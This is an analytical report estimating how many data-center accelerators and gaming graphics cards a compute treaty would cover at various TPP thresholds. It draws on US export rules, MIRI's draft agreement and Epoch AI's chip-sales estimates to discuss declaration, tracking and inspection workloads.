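# How many chips a compute treaty would cover at different thresholds, and the inspection work that follows

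## Coverage thresholds and the units used to count chips

A compute treaty is an agreement between states to limit the computing power used to develop artificial intelligence. Developers train large AI models on data-center accelerators, chips that carry out many multiplications at once, and a leading model takes thousands of them. No compute treaty is in force, but at least one full draft exists, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations a chip performs) and would approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

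The ceiling of 10²⁴ operations applies to a training run's total, which an inspector cannot count after the run ends. Chips are easier to find. Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator, performs up to 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, one H100 would take about 32 years to reach the ceiling, and a thousand would take a little under 12 days. Real runs reach perhaps half the rated speed, which doubles both times. Anyone who wants to break the ceiling within a useful period therefore needs many chips in one place or on one network, so a treaty can enforce the ceiling by regulating chips.

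Chips already in use therefore matter as well as new ones. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world total. They therefore reject the objection that a treaty could ignore existing chips because new production will soon dwarf them. This seems right for a fixed ceiling, because ten thousand hidden H100s can do the same work whether the world has two million accelerators or twenty million.

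The treaty must then specify which chips count, and its drafters have to pick a numerical threshold because there is no natural technical boundary. A gaming card does the same kind of arithmetic as an AI accelerator, but less of it. MIRI's draft covers hardware that was never intended for AI if owners can repurpose it, and MIRI acknowledges in its commentary that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips.

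### Per-chip and cluster thresholds

A per-chip threshold covers every chip rated at or above a stated performance, wherever it is. All chips of the same model have the same rating, so a manufacturer, customs officer or retailer can tell from the part number whether a chip is covered, without knowing what the buyer will do with it or how many others the buyer owns. However, a buyer can build a large machine from chips that each fall just below the threshold, and none of them will be covered. Lowering the threshold would cover those chips, but it would also cover a great many chips in homes and offices whose owners will never train a large model.

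A cluster threshold covers a set of co-located or networked chips once their combined capacity passes a stated amount. Scher and colleagues set the limit at the equivalent of 16 H100s. They don't have to define an AI chip, because the coalition monitors any set above the limit whose hardware could train or run AI models. Several hundred gaming cards in one room would be covered, although a single card would not. But coverage then depends on how the chips are arranged, which an owner can change in an afternoon and nobody can determine from the chip alone. Applying the rule requires knowing where the chips are, so a regime with a cluster threshold may still need records of individual chips that are subject to no other requirement.

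### Declaration, tracking and inspection

A treaty can require declaration, tracking or inspection of the chips it covers. Declaration means listing a chip in a register. Tracking means recording its later movements, such as a sale, a transfer to another site or a trip to the scrapyard. Inspection means checking the chip, physically or remotely. An inspector's visit takes orders of magnitude more work than a database entry, so a treaty could reasonably require declaration for every covered chip and inspection for only a few.

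MIRI's draft divides the tasks similarly. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies locate existing chips, the coalition tracks new ones from the factory to prevent smuggling out of the regime, and inspectors monitor what the chips do. Monitoring requires more than confirming that a declared chip is in its rack. Inspectors must also confirm that it is running an old model and not training a new one, and Scher and colleagues expect this second check to need continuing physical access at first.

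American export law already separates the duty to account for all the chips from the duty to test some of them, though for other purposes. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses sensitive exports for the US Commerce Department, set conditions for selling certain accelerators to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an exporter to state how many units of the product it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent laboratory must also review every shipment before it leaves the country, but it may test a representative sample of its own choosing. The duties can also depend on the type of shipment and its destination. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) sets out a license exception for shipments that require no notification to the agency, including transfers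 within Macau and certain other destinations.

### Total Processing Performance and performance density

BIS rates chips by Total Processing Performance (TPP), and most of the numbers that a treaty might borrow are in this unit. The full definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which restates the export classification numbered 3A090:

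TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. One such step multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts it as two operations, hence the factor of 2, and the product 2 × MacTOPS is usually the figure that a manufacturer prints on the data sheet. The bit length is the size of the numbers that go into the multiplication. For the H100, with 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, the sum is:

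989 × 16 = 15,824

The measure includes bit length because chips run faster at lower precision. Halving the bit length normally doubles the operations per second, so the product stays the same. At 8 bits the H100 reaches 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 is 15,832, which differs from 15,824 only through rounding. Where a chip yields different products at different bit lengths, the regulation uses the highest. On a strict reading the H100's figure is therefore 15,832, but MIRI's draft sets it at 15,824, and the difference is too small to matter.

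TPP's use of "dense" speeds matters much more. Some chips can skip part of the work when a matrix contains zeros in a suitable pattern, and manufacturers often advertise the faster "sparse" speed. The dense speed excludes this shortcut. Nvidia's *HGX Platform* page lists a sparse 16-bit speed of 16 petaFLOP/s (16,000 trillion operations per second) for a board with eight H100s, or 2,000 trillion per chip. Multiplying 2,000 by the bit length of 16 would give the H100 a TPP of 32,000, about double its true score and far above the highest threshold discussed below.

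TPP is also based on the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, which works less well for chips that a company designs for its own use than for chips on public sale. BIS addresses part of this problem by presuming that an advanced logic chip belongs in the strictest class of 3A090 when a foundry or packaging company wants to ship it. The company can rebut the presumption with ratings from an approved or authorized designer, or by showing that the finished package holds fewer than 30 billion transistors. A treaty register would probably need a similar rule for chips that arrive without a credible data sheet.

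Performance density is a chip's TPP divided by the area of its logic dies in square millimeters, counting only dies made with modern non-planar transistors. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 has a density of 6.0 if that area is 400 square millimeters, 3.0 if it is 800, and 1.5 if it is 1,600. All three chips have the same raw speed, but 3A090 puts the first in its strictest class, the second in a milder class and the third in neither. The density test catches small, efficient chips that a TPP threshold alone would miss and that a buyer could combine to replace one large chip.

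### Two definitions of the H100-equivalent

Totals in TPP are unwieldy, so most analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, which count each chip as a multiple of one H100's capacity. The multiple depends on which speeds one compares.

Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the world's stock of AI chips, rates each chip in its *AI Chip Sales* database by dividing the chip's peak dense 8-bit operations by those of the H100. MIRI's draft treats 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and a TPP of 15,824 as interchangeable measures, which they are for the H100. Epoch AI notes that using other bit lengths or TPP can change the ratios between chips, but that the choice usually does not matter because speed normally rises in proportion as bit length falls.

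The B300, the top accelerator in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, rather than the usual two. Nvidia's *DGX B300* data sheet gives a dense 4-bit speed of 108 petaFLOP/s for a server with eight of these chips, or 13,500 trillion operations per second for each chip. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* page has the same figure per chip. For 8-bit work, the data sheet lists a sparse speed of 72 petaFLOP/s. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, gives the dense value as 36 petaFLOP/s. The table shows the consequences, with its last two columns calculated from these published speeds and the 16-bit figure on the HGX page, halved to remove sparsity.

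| Number format | B300 speed, dense (trillion operations per second) | Speed × bits | Multiple of an H100 (15,824) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit (FP4) | 13,500 | 54,000 | 3.4 |
| 8-bit (FP8) | 4,500 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| 16-bit (FP16) | 2,250 | 36,000 | 2.3 |

Since the regulation takes the highest product, the B300's TPP is 54,000. A million B300s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's method and 3.4 million by TPP, about 50% more. MIRI's definition supports either total, depending on which half of its sentence one applies. Epoch AI puts the uncertainty in most of its sales estimates at a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so the choice of unit can change a total about as much as the uncertainty in sales does.

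The data sheets can mislead in two other ways. The B300's sparse 4-bit figure is 144 petaFLOP/s for eight chips. Halving it, the usual way to get the dense figure, gives 72 instead of the correct 108, and a TPP of 36,000, which is the correct score for the older B200. Nvidia also cut the chip's speed on 8-bit integers (not 8-bit floating-point numbers) to 3 petaOPS for eight chips, which gives a TPP of 3,000 per chip. A treaty that named the integer format would therefore rate one of the most powerful accelerators on sale below 4,800. To prevent this, a treaty would need to keep the clause that takes the highest value across formats.

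Even the name "B300" can refer to more than one version of the chip. Nvidia's *GB300 NVL72*, a cabinet with 72 chips of the same design, has a dense 4-bit speed of 1,080 petaFLOP/s. That is 15,000 teraFLOP/s per chip, which gives each chip a TPP of 60,000. A register would have to record which version it lists.

The Institute for Progress argues that TPP is misleading for comparing chip generations because it treats 4-bit and 8-bit operations as equally useful once they are scaled by bit length. In December 2025 the institute knew of no frontier developer that had trained a large model using pure 4-bit arithmetic, and it expected only partial gains from 4-bit arithmetic when companies run finished models. On that evidence, the B300's extra 4-bit speed had mostly yet to prove useful. The institute estimated that, with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would gain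 between 21 and 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026, depending on whether Blackwell chips are measured at 8 or 4 bits. An earlier institute report, which used TPP, had put the ratio at 31.

The case for using TPP in a treaty is still fairly strong. A limit has to cover what owners might do with a chip next year, and developers have a strong incentive to learn to train at 4 bits. TPP also has a legal definition. The sensible course is to count in TPP, with one H100-equivalent set at 15,824, and to say where a published estimate depends on the 8-bit definition.

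The choice of rating does not affect whether a per-chip threshold covers the B300, which exceeds every threshold considered below at either 36,000 or 54,000 TPP. It does affect how many chips fit under a limit on total TPP. An American export exception set such a limit. According to the notice *New BIS License Type C75*, the exception allowed each end user outside China and certain other countries up to 26.9 million TPP of advanced chips per calendar year. That is equivalent to 1,700 H100s, or 498 B300s at their legal rating of 54,000. At the 8-bit rating of 36,000, the limit would have allowed 747 B300s. Because the limit applied to each buyer's total over a year, regardless of where the chips ended up, it was neither a per-chip nor a cluster threshold. However, the number of chips allowed under a cluster threshold would also depend on the rating used.

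### Where the five candidate lines come from

This report tests five possible per-chip thresholds. Four are TPP values from American export rules, and the fifth covers every discrete graphics card, meaning a graphics processor on its own board rather than built into the main processor.

| Candidate line | Source | What the source adds to the number |
|---|---|---|
| TPP 21,000 | US licensing policy for China and Macau, January 2026 | The number is a ceiling for easier review; memory bandwidth must also be below 6,500 GB/s |
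| TPP 4,800 | Classification 3A090.a | Nothing: this value suffices by itself |
| TPP 2,400 | Classification 3A090.b | TPP below 4,800, density from 1.6 to under 5.92, data-center chips only |
| TPP 1,600 | Classifications 3A090.a and 3A090.b | Density of at least 5.92 (a) or from 3.2 to under 5.92 (b), data-center chips only |
| Every discrete graphics card | No export rule | No performance test |

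The three lower numbers date from October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the first American controls on AI chips, issued a year earlier. They remain in the 2025 text of 3A090. In April 2026, the bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved a deadline in a note to that classification but did not change the performance values.

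Commentators often refer to "the" export threshold, which can be confusing because there is more than one. The Institute for Progress puts the H100 at almost ten times the control threshold. That matches the 1,600 threshold, but the H100 is only 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold.

The 2,400 and 1,600 TPP thresholds cover far fewer chips in the regulation than the numbers alone suggest. Both also depend on performance density, and a note to 3A090 exempts any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that its maker neither designed nor markets for data centers. Gaming cards between 1,600 and 4,800 are therefore free of American control. As treaty thresholds, the same numbers apply to TPP alone, so a chip at or above the line counts whatever its die area or intended market. This makes the thresholds simpler to apply and removes the incentive to sell an accelerator as a gaming card. It also brings in consumer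 hardware that BIS chose to leave out, so the number of chips that 3A090 controls is no guide to the number that a treaty would cover at 1,600.

The 21,000 threshold needs even more care because it was set as an upper limit on the chips the United States may agree to sell to China. The January 2026 rule (91 Fed. Reg. 1684) moved some exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security names the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X as examples. A treaty that used 21,000 as a floor would cover only chips above that level, which would exclude every H100, with its TPP of 15,824.

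Using 21,000 as a plain TPP line also drops the memory condition. Under the American test, a chip that reaches either the TPP limit or the memory limit does not qualify for the easier review. A chip with modest arithmetic performance and very fast memory would therefore fail that test but escape a treaty line at 21,000. Fast memory helps most with running finished models, which matters less to a treaty about training, but still enough that a drafter could not ignore it. The B300 exceeds both limits, with memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second.

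BIS set these numbers to decide which sales require a license and which applications merit consideration, with American industry and particular products in mind. It did not base them on an analysis of what a treaty would need. They are still useful as test values because they are exactly defined and far enough apart to produce different results.

The last line has no basis in existing law and marks the outer limit of what anyone might try to cover. It is worth considering because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year, so the size of cluster that a treaty must watch shrinks at the same rate. If the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, think it would be wrong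 to try, and propose restrictions on research partly to avoid reaching that point. The estimate concerns clusters and does not carry over directly to single chips, but for scale, the drop from 4,800 to 1,600 equals one year of that decline. One allowance in American export rules moves the opposite way. For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the transistor count below which a foundry is free from the presumption of control rises from 30 billion to 35 billion in 2027 and to 40 billion in 2029.

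## How many data-center accelerators exist

Nobody keeps a public register of AI accelerators, and most of the companies that design them don't publish unit sales. The best substitute is Epoch AI's sales database. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how it estimates deliveries for six designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and Cambricon. By these estimates, buyers had received a little over 20 million data-center accelerators by the end of 2025, with a combined capacity of about 20 million H100s. By the end of September 2026 the totals were probably near 30 million chips and 40 million H100-equivalents, but those numbers come from extending a trend.

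### Dividing Nvidia's revenue by its prices

The estimate for Nvidia starts with the compute revenue of its data center division, which the company reports each quarter separately from networking (the cables and switches that connect chips). Compute revenue was $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, $38.9 billion in the year to January 2024, $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025, and $111.0 billion in the nine months to October 2025. Epoch AI treats 95 to 99% of this as hardware revenue, because the reported figure also includes some software and cloud rental.

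Epoch AI then divides the revenue among chip models. Nvidia doesn't publish a regular breakdown, but its executives give fairly specific hints when they present results. They put Blackwell revenue at $11 billion for the quarter that ended in January 2025, about a third of data center sales. One quarter later, they put it at nearly 70% of compute revenue. For the versions that Nvidia weakened to comply with export rules, Epoch AI uses China's share of sales, which was between 13% and 20% while those exports were legal.

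Dividing each model's revenue by its average price then gives the number of chips. Epoch AI's price ranges, drawn from news reports and analysts, are $10,000 to $15,000 for an A100 (the generation before the H100), $27,000 to $35,000 for an H100 in 2023, and $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200 in its usual rack-mounted form. At the B200 prices, the $11 billion of Blackwell revenue would correspond to between 262,000 and 333,000 chips.

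Price is the weakest input to the chip count. Reports often quote the price of a whole server, and Nvidia sells some of its chips inside servers, so part of its compute revenue pays for other components. One 2023 estimate put Nvidia's own servers at a fifth of its data center revenue, which would keep those other components below 10% of revenue. Epoch AI doesn't model this in detail and widens its price ranges instead. An average price that is 10% too high makes the count about 9% too low.

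### Comparing the model with Nvidia's disclosures

Nvidia is the only designer whose modeled totals can be compared with a broad company disclosure. In late 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) outside China through October for $100 billion, which works out to an average of $25,000 a chip.

Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of the revenue to Hopper. That would buy 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000. Huang is unlikely to have rounded 5 million down to 4 million, so Epoch AI infers that the average price was closer to $30,000 and that he rounded the revenue heavily. Its final estimate is 4.3 million chips.

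The extra $26 billion could have other sources. Some may have come from server components, software beyond the few percent that the model allows, or A100 or Blackwell chips. Some certainly came from the L40, a lower-grade data-center card that the model sets to zero. But one analyst forecast only $2 billion to $3 billion of L40 sales for 2023, and Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that the card brought in close to $20 billion.

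The 4.3 million and 4 million figures are also not fully independent. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the team found a code error in January 2026 that had applied higher prices than intended to 2024 and 2025. Correcting it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's disclosure, so the team raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. This is a reasonable way to use a disclosure, but it means the team partly fitted the Hopper count to Huang's number and cannot also use that number to confirm the count.

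The model's Blackwell estimate through October 2025 is 2.54 million chips (1.6 million B200s and 940,000 B300s), below the 3 million implied by Huang's disclosure. His slide showed 6 million because he counted the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. Rounding can't explain the difference, since 2.54 million packages contain only about 5.1 million pieces. Epoch AI suggests that it may have assumed Blackwell prices that were too high, underestimated sales of cheaper variants, or credited some Blackwell revenue to Hopper.

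The last explanation accounts for part of the gap at most. If the model has 300,000 Hoppers too many, they represent roughly $8 billion. At about $38,000 each, that money would buy some 220,000 Blackwells, a little under half of the missing 460,000. The two generations total 6.84 million chips in the model and 7 million in the disclosure, a difference of only 2%, so the total number of Nvidia chips outside China is fairly certain. Their computing capacity is less certain, because Epoch AI rates a Blackwell at about 2.5 H100s, and the missing Blackwells alone would add nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

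Huang's figures exclude China, so they can't be used to check estimates for the A800, H800 and H20, the models Nvidia made for that market. The H20 is by far the most numerous of the three. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 963,000 H20s for 2024, close to the 1 million that analysts gave Reuters for that year, and to a cumulative 1.5 million by the third quarter of 2025, when sales dwindled. Both 2024 estimates rely on similar reported prices, so their agreement is only modest evidence that they are right.

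### How the method changes for other designers

Google designs its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) largely for its own use, so they have had no market price. It buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that handles the physical design and orders the manufacturing. Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue for 2024 and has said that custom accelerators make up 65 to 70% of its AI chip revenue. Subtracting the roughly $1 billion that Meta spent suggests that Google spent $7 billion to $7.5 billion. The same method gives $11 billion to $13 billion for 2025.

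Epoch AI then estimates the price of each chip by adding up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and supporting parts, and applying a profit margin for Broadcom of 50 to 65%. At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 sells for $2,500. The resulting prices run from about $2,300 for a TPU v4i, an older chip for running trained models, to $12,000 for the much more powerful v7. Because prices vary this much, converting spending into a number of chips also requires knowing which versions Broadcom was making in each quarter, and for this Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts.

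Estimates of total TPU capacity depend heavily on the mix of chip versions. In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its capacity estimate by 36% but its chip count by only 5%, mainly because it assumed that production had moved to newer versions sooner. The calculation is also getting harder because more of Broadcom's revenue has to be assigned to buyers other than Google. According to Broadcom's chief executive, cited in Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*, shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta are now growing alongside Google's own.

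AMD reports a single revenue figure for its data center division, which combines Instinct accelerators with ordinary server processors. The most reliable figure for Instinct alone is that sales exceeded $5 billion in 2024. For each quarter of 2025, Epoch AI assumes an Instinct share of between 25% and 53%, based on product launches and AMD's remarks about demand. Both the revenue and the prices are estimates, but AMD sells so few chips that these estimates barely affect the world total.

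Estimates of chip numbers can be far off, as happened with Amazon's Trainium2. In early January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that 2.5 million had been delivered. It started from two Amazon campuses that, judging by satellite images and company statements, held about a million of the chips. It then scaled this up using assumptions about what share of the Trainium2 chips used by Anthropic, Amazon's largest chip customer, were at those campuses, and what share of all Trainium2 chips Anthropic used. In February Amazon announced that 1.4 million had "landed", and in March Epoch AI cut its estimate to match. The earlier figure was 1.8 times the revised one, which is outside the margin of about 1.5 times that the database gives for most of its estimates. In a note beside the old entries, Epoch AI had said it was relatively confident that the total exceeded 2 million.

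Epoch AI is still least confident in its Amazon figures, now mainly those for the older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips. The evidence is consistent with anywhere from 200,000 to 1 million deliveries of these chips in 2024. Each has about a fifth of an H100's capacity, so the error is small in H100-equivalents, but a treaty register would have to list every chip. Epoch's estimates for 2025 omit the newer Trainium3. In February 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast production of about 180,000.

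Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and chooses among outside estimates, which disagree widely. For 2025, SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 Ascend chips, most of them the newer 910C. The brokerage Bernstein expected 700,000, split evenly between the 910B and 910C. The US Commerce Department estimated 200,000, possibly because it counted only chips made entirely within China. Epoch AI settles on 200,000 of the 910B and 600,000 of the 910C, and advises readers not to take its intervals for these units too literally. Published speeds for the 910B also vary, from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, so even an exact count would leave the capacity uncertain.

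Chips from Cambricon, a much smaller Chinese designer, are easier to count because the company publishes unit sales. Its annual report for 2025 lists sales of 117,436 chips of all kinds. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 7,200 of these were small embedded chips, by dividing the revenue from such chips by their average price of about 471 yuan. It attributes the other 110,000 to the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's accelerator. The annual report also implies sales of about 25,000 Siyuan 590s in 2024, which agrees with independent estimates.

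### Counts by model

Epoch AI last updated the sales database on 24 November 2026, according to its *AI chips*. The table below adds up the quarterly medians by model from the 28 January 2026 edition, but uses the corrected total for Trainium2 and includes Cambricon. The sales data run to late October 2025 for Nvidia, the start of November for Google, September for AMD, and December for the other three.

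The low end of each range in brackets is the sum of the quarterly 5th percentiles, and the high end is the sum of the 95th percentiles. These ranges are 90% intervals only if an error in one quarter recurs in all the others, as an error in price might. If the errors are independent, the true intervals are narrower. For Trainium2, the range is Epoch AI's rough allowance of plus or minus 10%.

| Designer | Chip | Units (thousands) | H100-equivalents, 8-bit (thousands) |
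|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | A100 | 896 (688–1,164) | 282 (217–367) |
| Nvidia | A800 | 121 (93–158) | 38 (29–50) |
| Nvidia | H100 and H200 | 4,307 (3,641–5,090) | 4,307 (3,641–5,090) |
| Nvidia | H800 | 116 (94–144) | 116 (94–144) |
| Nvidia | H20 | 1,495 (1,185–1,892) | 224 (177–283) |
| Nvidia | B200 | 1,602 (1,370–1,869) | 4,047 (3,460–4,722) |
| Nvidia | B300 | 937 (797–1,104) | 2,366 (2,013–2,790) |
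| Google | TPU v4 and v4i | 293 (193–410) | 39 (26–54) |
| Google | TPU v5e | 2,358 (1,601–3,290) | 468 (318–653) |
| Google | TPU v5p | 665 (402–956) | 308 (187–443) |
| Google | TPU v6e | 2,264 (1,707–2,908) | 2,100 (1,583–2,698) |
| Google | TPU v7 | 80 (38–123) | 187 (88–287) |
| Amazon | Trainium1 and Inferentia | 200 to 1,000 | 38 to 192 |
| Amazon | Trainium2 | 1,400 (1,260–1,540) | 944 (849–1,038) |
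| AMD | MI250X | 45 (25–68) | 9 (5–13) |
| AMD | MI300A | 114 (80–153) | 113 (79–151) |
| AMD | MI300X | 502 (378–659) | 663 (500–870) |
| AMD | MI325X | 79 (44–132) | 105 (58–174) |
| AMD | MI350X | 40 (29–54) | 94 (67–127) |
| AMD | MI355X | 12 (8–17) | 32 (20–44) |
| Huawei | Ascend 910B | 600 (500–766) | 209 (157–279) |
| Huawei | Ascend 910C | 650 (525–800) | 499 (408–620) |
| Cambricon | Siyuan 590 | 135 (no interval) | 35 (no interval) |

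Nvidia accounts for 9.5 million chips, or 11.4 million H100-equivalents. Google accounts for 5.7 million chips but only 3.1 million H100-equivalents, because most TPUs are weaker than an H100. The table totals 18.9 to 19.7 million chips, depending on the older Amazon models, and a little over 17 million H100-equivalents.

The H20 and the TPU v5e together make up about a fifth of the chips but only 4% of the capacity. The difference matters for a treaty because its paperwork grows with the number of chips it covers, while its security value grows with their capacity. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is just under one of the candidate thresholds, so setting that threshold slightly lower would bring 1.5 million more chips under the treaty.

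Measured by TPP, the 937,000 B300s would count as about 3.6 million H100-equivalents instead of 2.4 million, because Epoch AI's estimates assume the rack-mounted version, which is rated at 60,000 TPP.

### The total at the end of 2025, and since

Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, a chart from a data-graphics site, gives shipments for the full fourth quarter of 2025: 2.96 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. The chart uses Epoch AI's 8-bit definition, and its Huawei figure matches Epoch AI's. Replacing the incomplete quarter with these figures brings the stock to about 20.4 million H100-equivalents on 31 December 2025. Epoch AI gives a rounded cumulative total of 20 million.

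A July 2026 paper credits Epoch AI with a count of 20.2 million "chips". The number is very probably in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI states its cumulative totals in that unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* likewise gave the world total as more than 15 million H100s' worth of capacity.

Converting the late-2025 shipments back into physical chips gives a total of between 20.2 and 21.4 million units at the end of the year, close to the total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The size of the figure therefore doesn't show which unit it uses. The two totals happened to be close because the older chips in the stock are mostly weaker than an H100 and the newer ones mostly stronger. Reading 20.2 million as a count of physical chips would have been about right for December 2025, but reading a later total that way would be badly wrong.

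Epoch AI finds that the capacity sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Sales were 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. At that growth rate, they would be 5.7, 7.1 and 9.0 million in the next three quarters, bringing the total stock to about 42 million at the end of September 2026. Epoch AI also reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that figure refers to the whole stock, the total would be about 41 million, though this is a weak check because both growth rates come from the same database. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not yet statistically significant, so 40 million seems a fair round number.

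The number of physical chips has grown more slowly. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, or 2.5 per chip, which is about the same as a B300. If the average accelerator sold in 2026 was worth 2 to 2.5 H100s, the first nine months added about 9 to 11 million chips, bringing the stock to about 30 million. Either total could plausibly be a fifth too high or too low.

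### Chips outside the database

Epoch AI tracks flagship accelerators, but a treaty would cover others too. The main Nvidia data-center product it leaves out is the L40. L40 sales were forecast at $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. If that forecast was right, and assuming a price of about $10,000 per card, buyers took 200,000 to 300,000 L40s that year. Epoch's model counts this revenue as Hopper revenue, which adds perhaps 65,000 to 100,000 nonexistent H100s to its total.

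Epoch AI also leaves out several designers and puts their combined share at probably less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed hundreds of thousands of its own MTIA chips, most of them likely older versions with a small fraction of an H100's capacity. Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 accelerators in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper, but it later wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory and probably fell short. Microsoft has deployed an unknown number of its Maia chips. The smaller specialists Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova have published little or nothing about how many chips they ship. Despite their modest capacity, the omitted chips may be numerous, since Meta's alone could add more entries to a register than all of Cambricon's.

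The records also start late, in 2022 for Nvidia, near the end of 2022 for Google, and in 2024 for AMD, Amazon and Huawei. Nvidia first shipped the A100 in June 2020, so the table's count of 896,000 A100s excludes the first year and a half of sales. These gaps hardly affect the total capacity, but an inspector who found an undeclared A100 from 2021 could not conclude that the owner had hidden it from the people making the estimates.

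Epoch AI tries to count chips that are ready for a buyer to install, whether or not they are running yet, and leaves out stock that Nvidia has not delivered. When a treaty took effect, it would therefore have to deal with some chips still in warehouses and others that had left the factory but were not in the estimates.

### Retirement and failure

The totals above are cumulative deliveries, and Epoch AI does not subtract chips that owners have since removed. It considers a working life of three to six years likely. Including removed chips has little effect on estimates of capacity, because most capacity is new. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of the year.

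Retirement reduces the number of chips in service by a larger share than it reduces computing capacity. If every accelerator left service exactly three years after its sale, 2.3 million of the chips in Epoch AI's records would have been retired by the end of September 2026, about 8% of the units but only 2.5% of the capacity. With a life of six years, none would retire before 2028. The actual number retired depends mostly on when a few large buyers choose to replace their hardware, since five companies held about 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. With 30 million chips in service, each percentage point in the annual failure rate would remove another 300,000 from racks every year.

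A treaty could not drop retired chips from its count. An owner may retire an A100 because a newer chip does more work for the same electricity, but the old one can still train a model for somebody else. If the absolute number of unmonitored chips is what matters, as Scher and colleagues argue, a retired accelerator should stay on the register until someone has confirmed its destruction. A treaty's count should therefore be closer to cumulative deliveries than to the number of chips in use. Epoch AI ignores retirements, which tends to overstate the number of chips in use but suits a treaty count fairly well.

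## How many workstation and gaming cards exist

Roughly 240 million desktop graphics cards were probably in use at the end of September 2026, compared with about 30 million accelerators. Only about 4 million of those cards were RTX 4090s or 5090s, the most powerful gaming models of Nvidia's last two generations. The 240 million estimate comes from adding up years of shipments, and the 4 million estimate also depends on a survey of gamers, so both are rougher than the accelerator totals.

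### What the shipment figures include

Most public figures on graphics cards come from one Californian market-research firm, Jon Peddie Research (JPR). JPR counted 44.28 million desktop cards shipped in 2025, up from 34.7 million in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia dominates gaming GPU market with 95 percent share* (2026). The firm's president, Peddie (2026), put shipments for the first quarter of 2026 at 11.8 million in *Q1’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -0.6% from last quarter*. Shipments rose to 12.5 million in the second quarter, and Peddie (2026), in *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter*, suggests that buyers were rushing to beat price rises. Shipments fell to 11.2 million in the third quarter, which Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, attributes to the AI industry's demand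 for memory chips, which made cards more expensive.

JPR calls these cards add-in boards. Each has a discrete graphics processor and its own memory. Dow's *Supply shortages and mining batter the AIB market* lists desktop PCs, workstations, servers, cryptocurrency-mining farms and scientific instruments among the machines that use them. The counts come from the companies that supply the graphics chips, so a gaming card counts as a desktop card even if the buyer puts it in a server. The total already includes workstation cards, so adding a separate estimate for them would count them twice.

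It is less clear whether the total includes data-center boards. Jon Peddie Research's *Add-in Board report* covers them, but the firm also estimates them separately. Peddie (2026), in *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter*, estimates that 3.75 million data-center graphics processors shipped in the third quarter and excludes them from the PC total. The headline count of desktop cards probably excludes them too. The firm divides that count by shipments of desktop processors to find what share of desktops have a card (89% in the second quarter), and the ratio would mean little if millions of the boards were in data centers. If the count includes them, about a quarter of the second-quarter cards are accelerators that Epoch AI has already counted.

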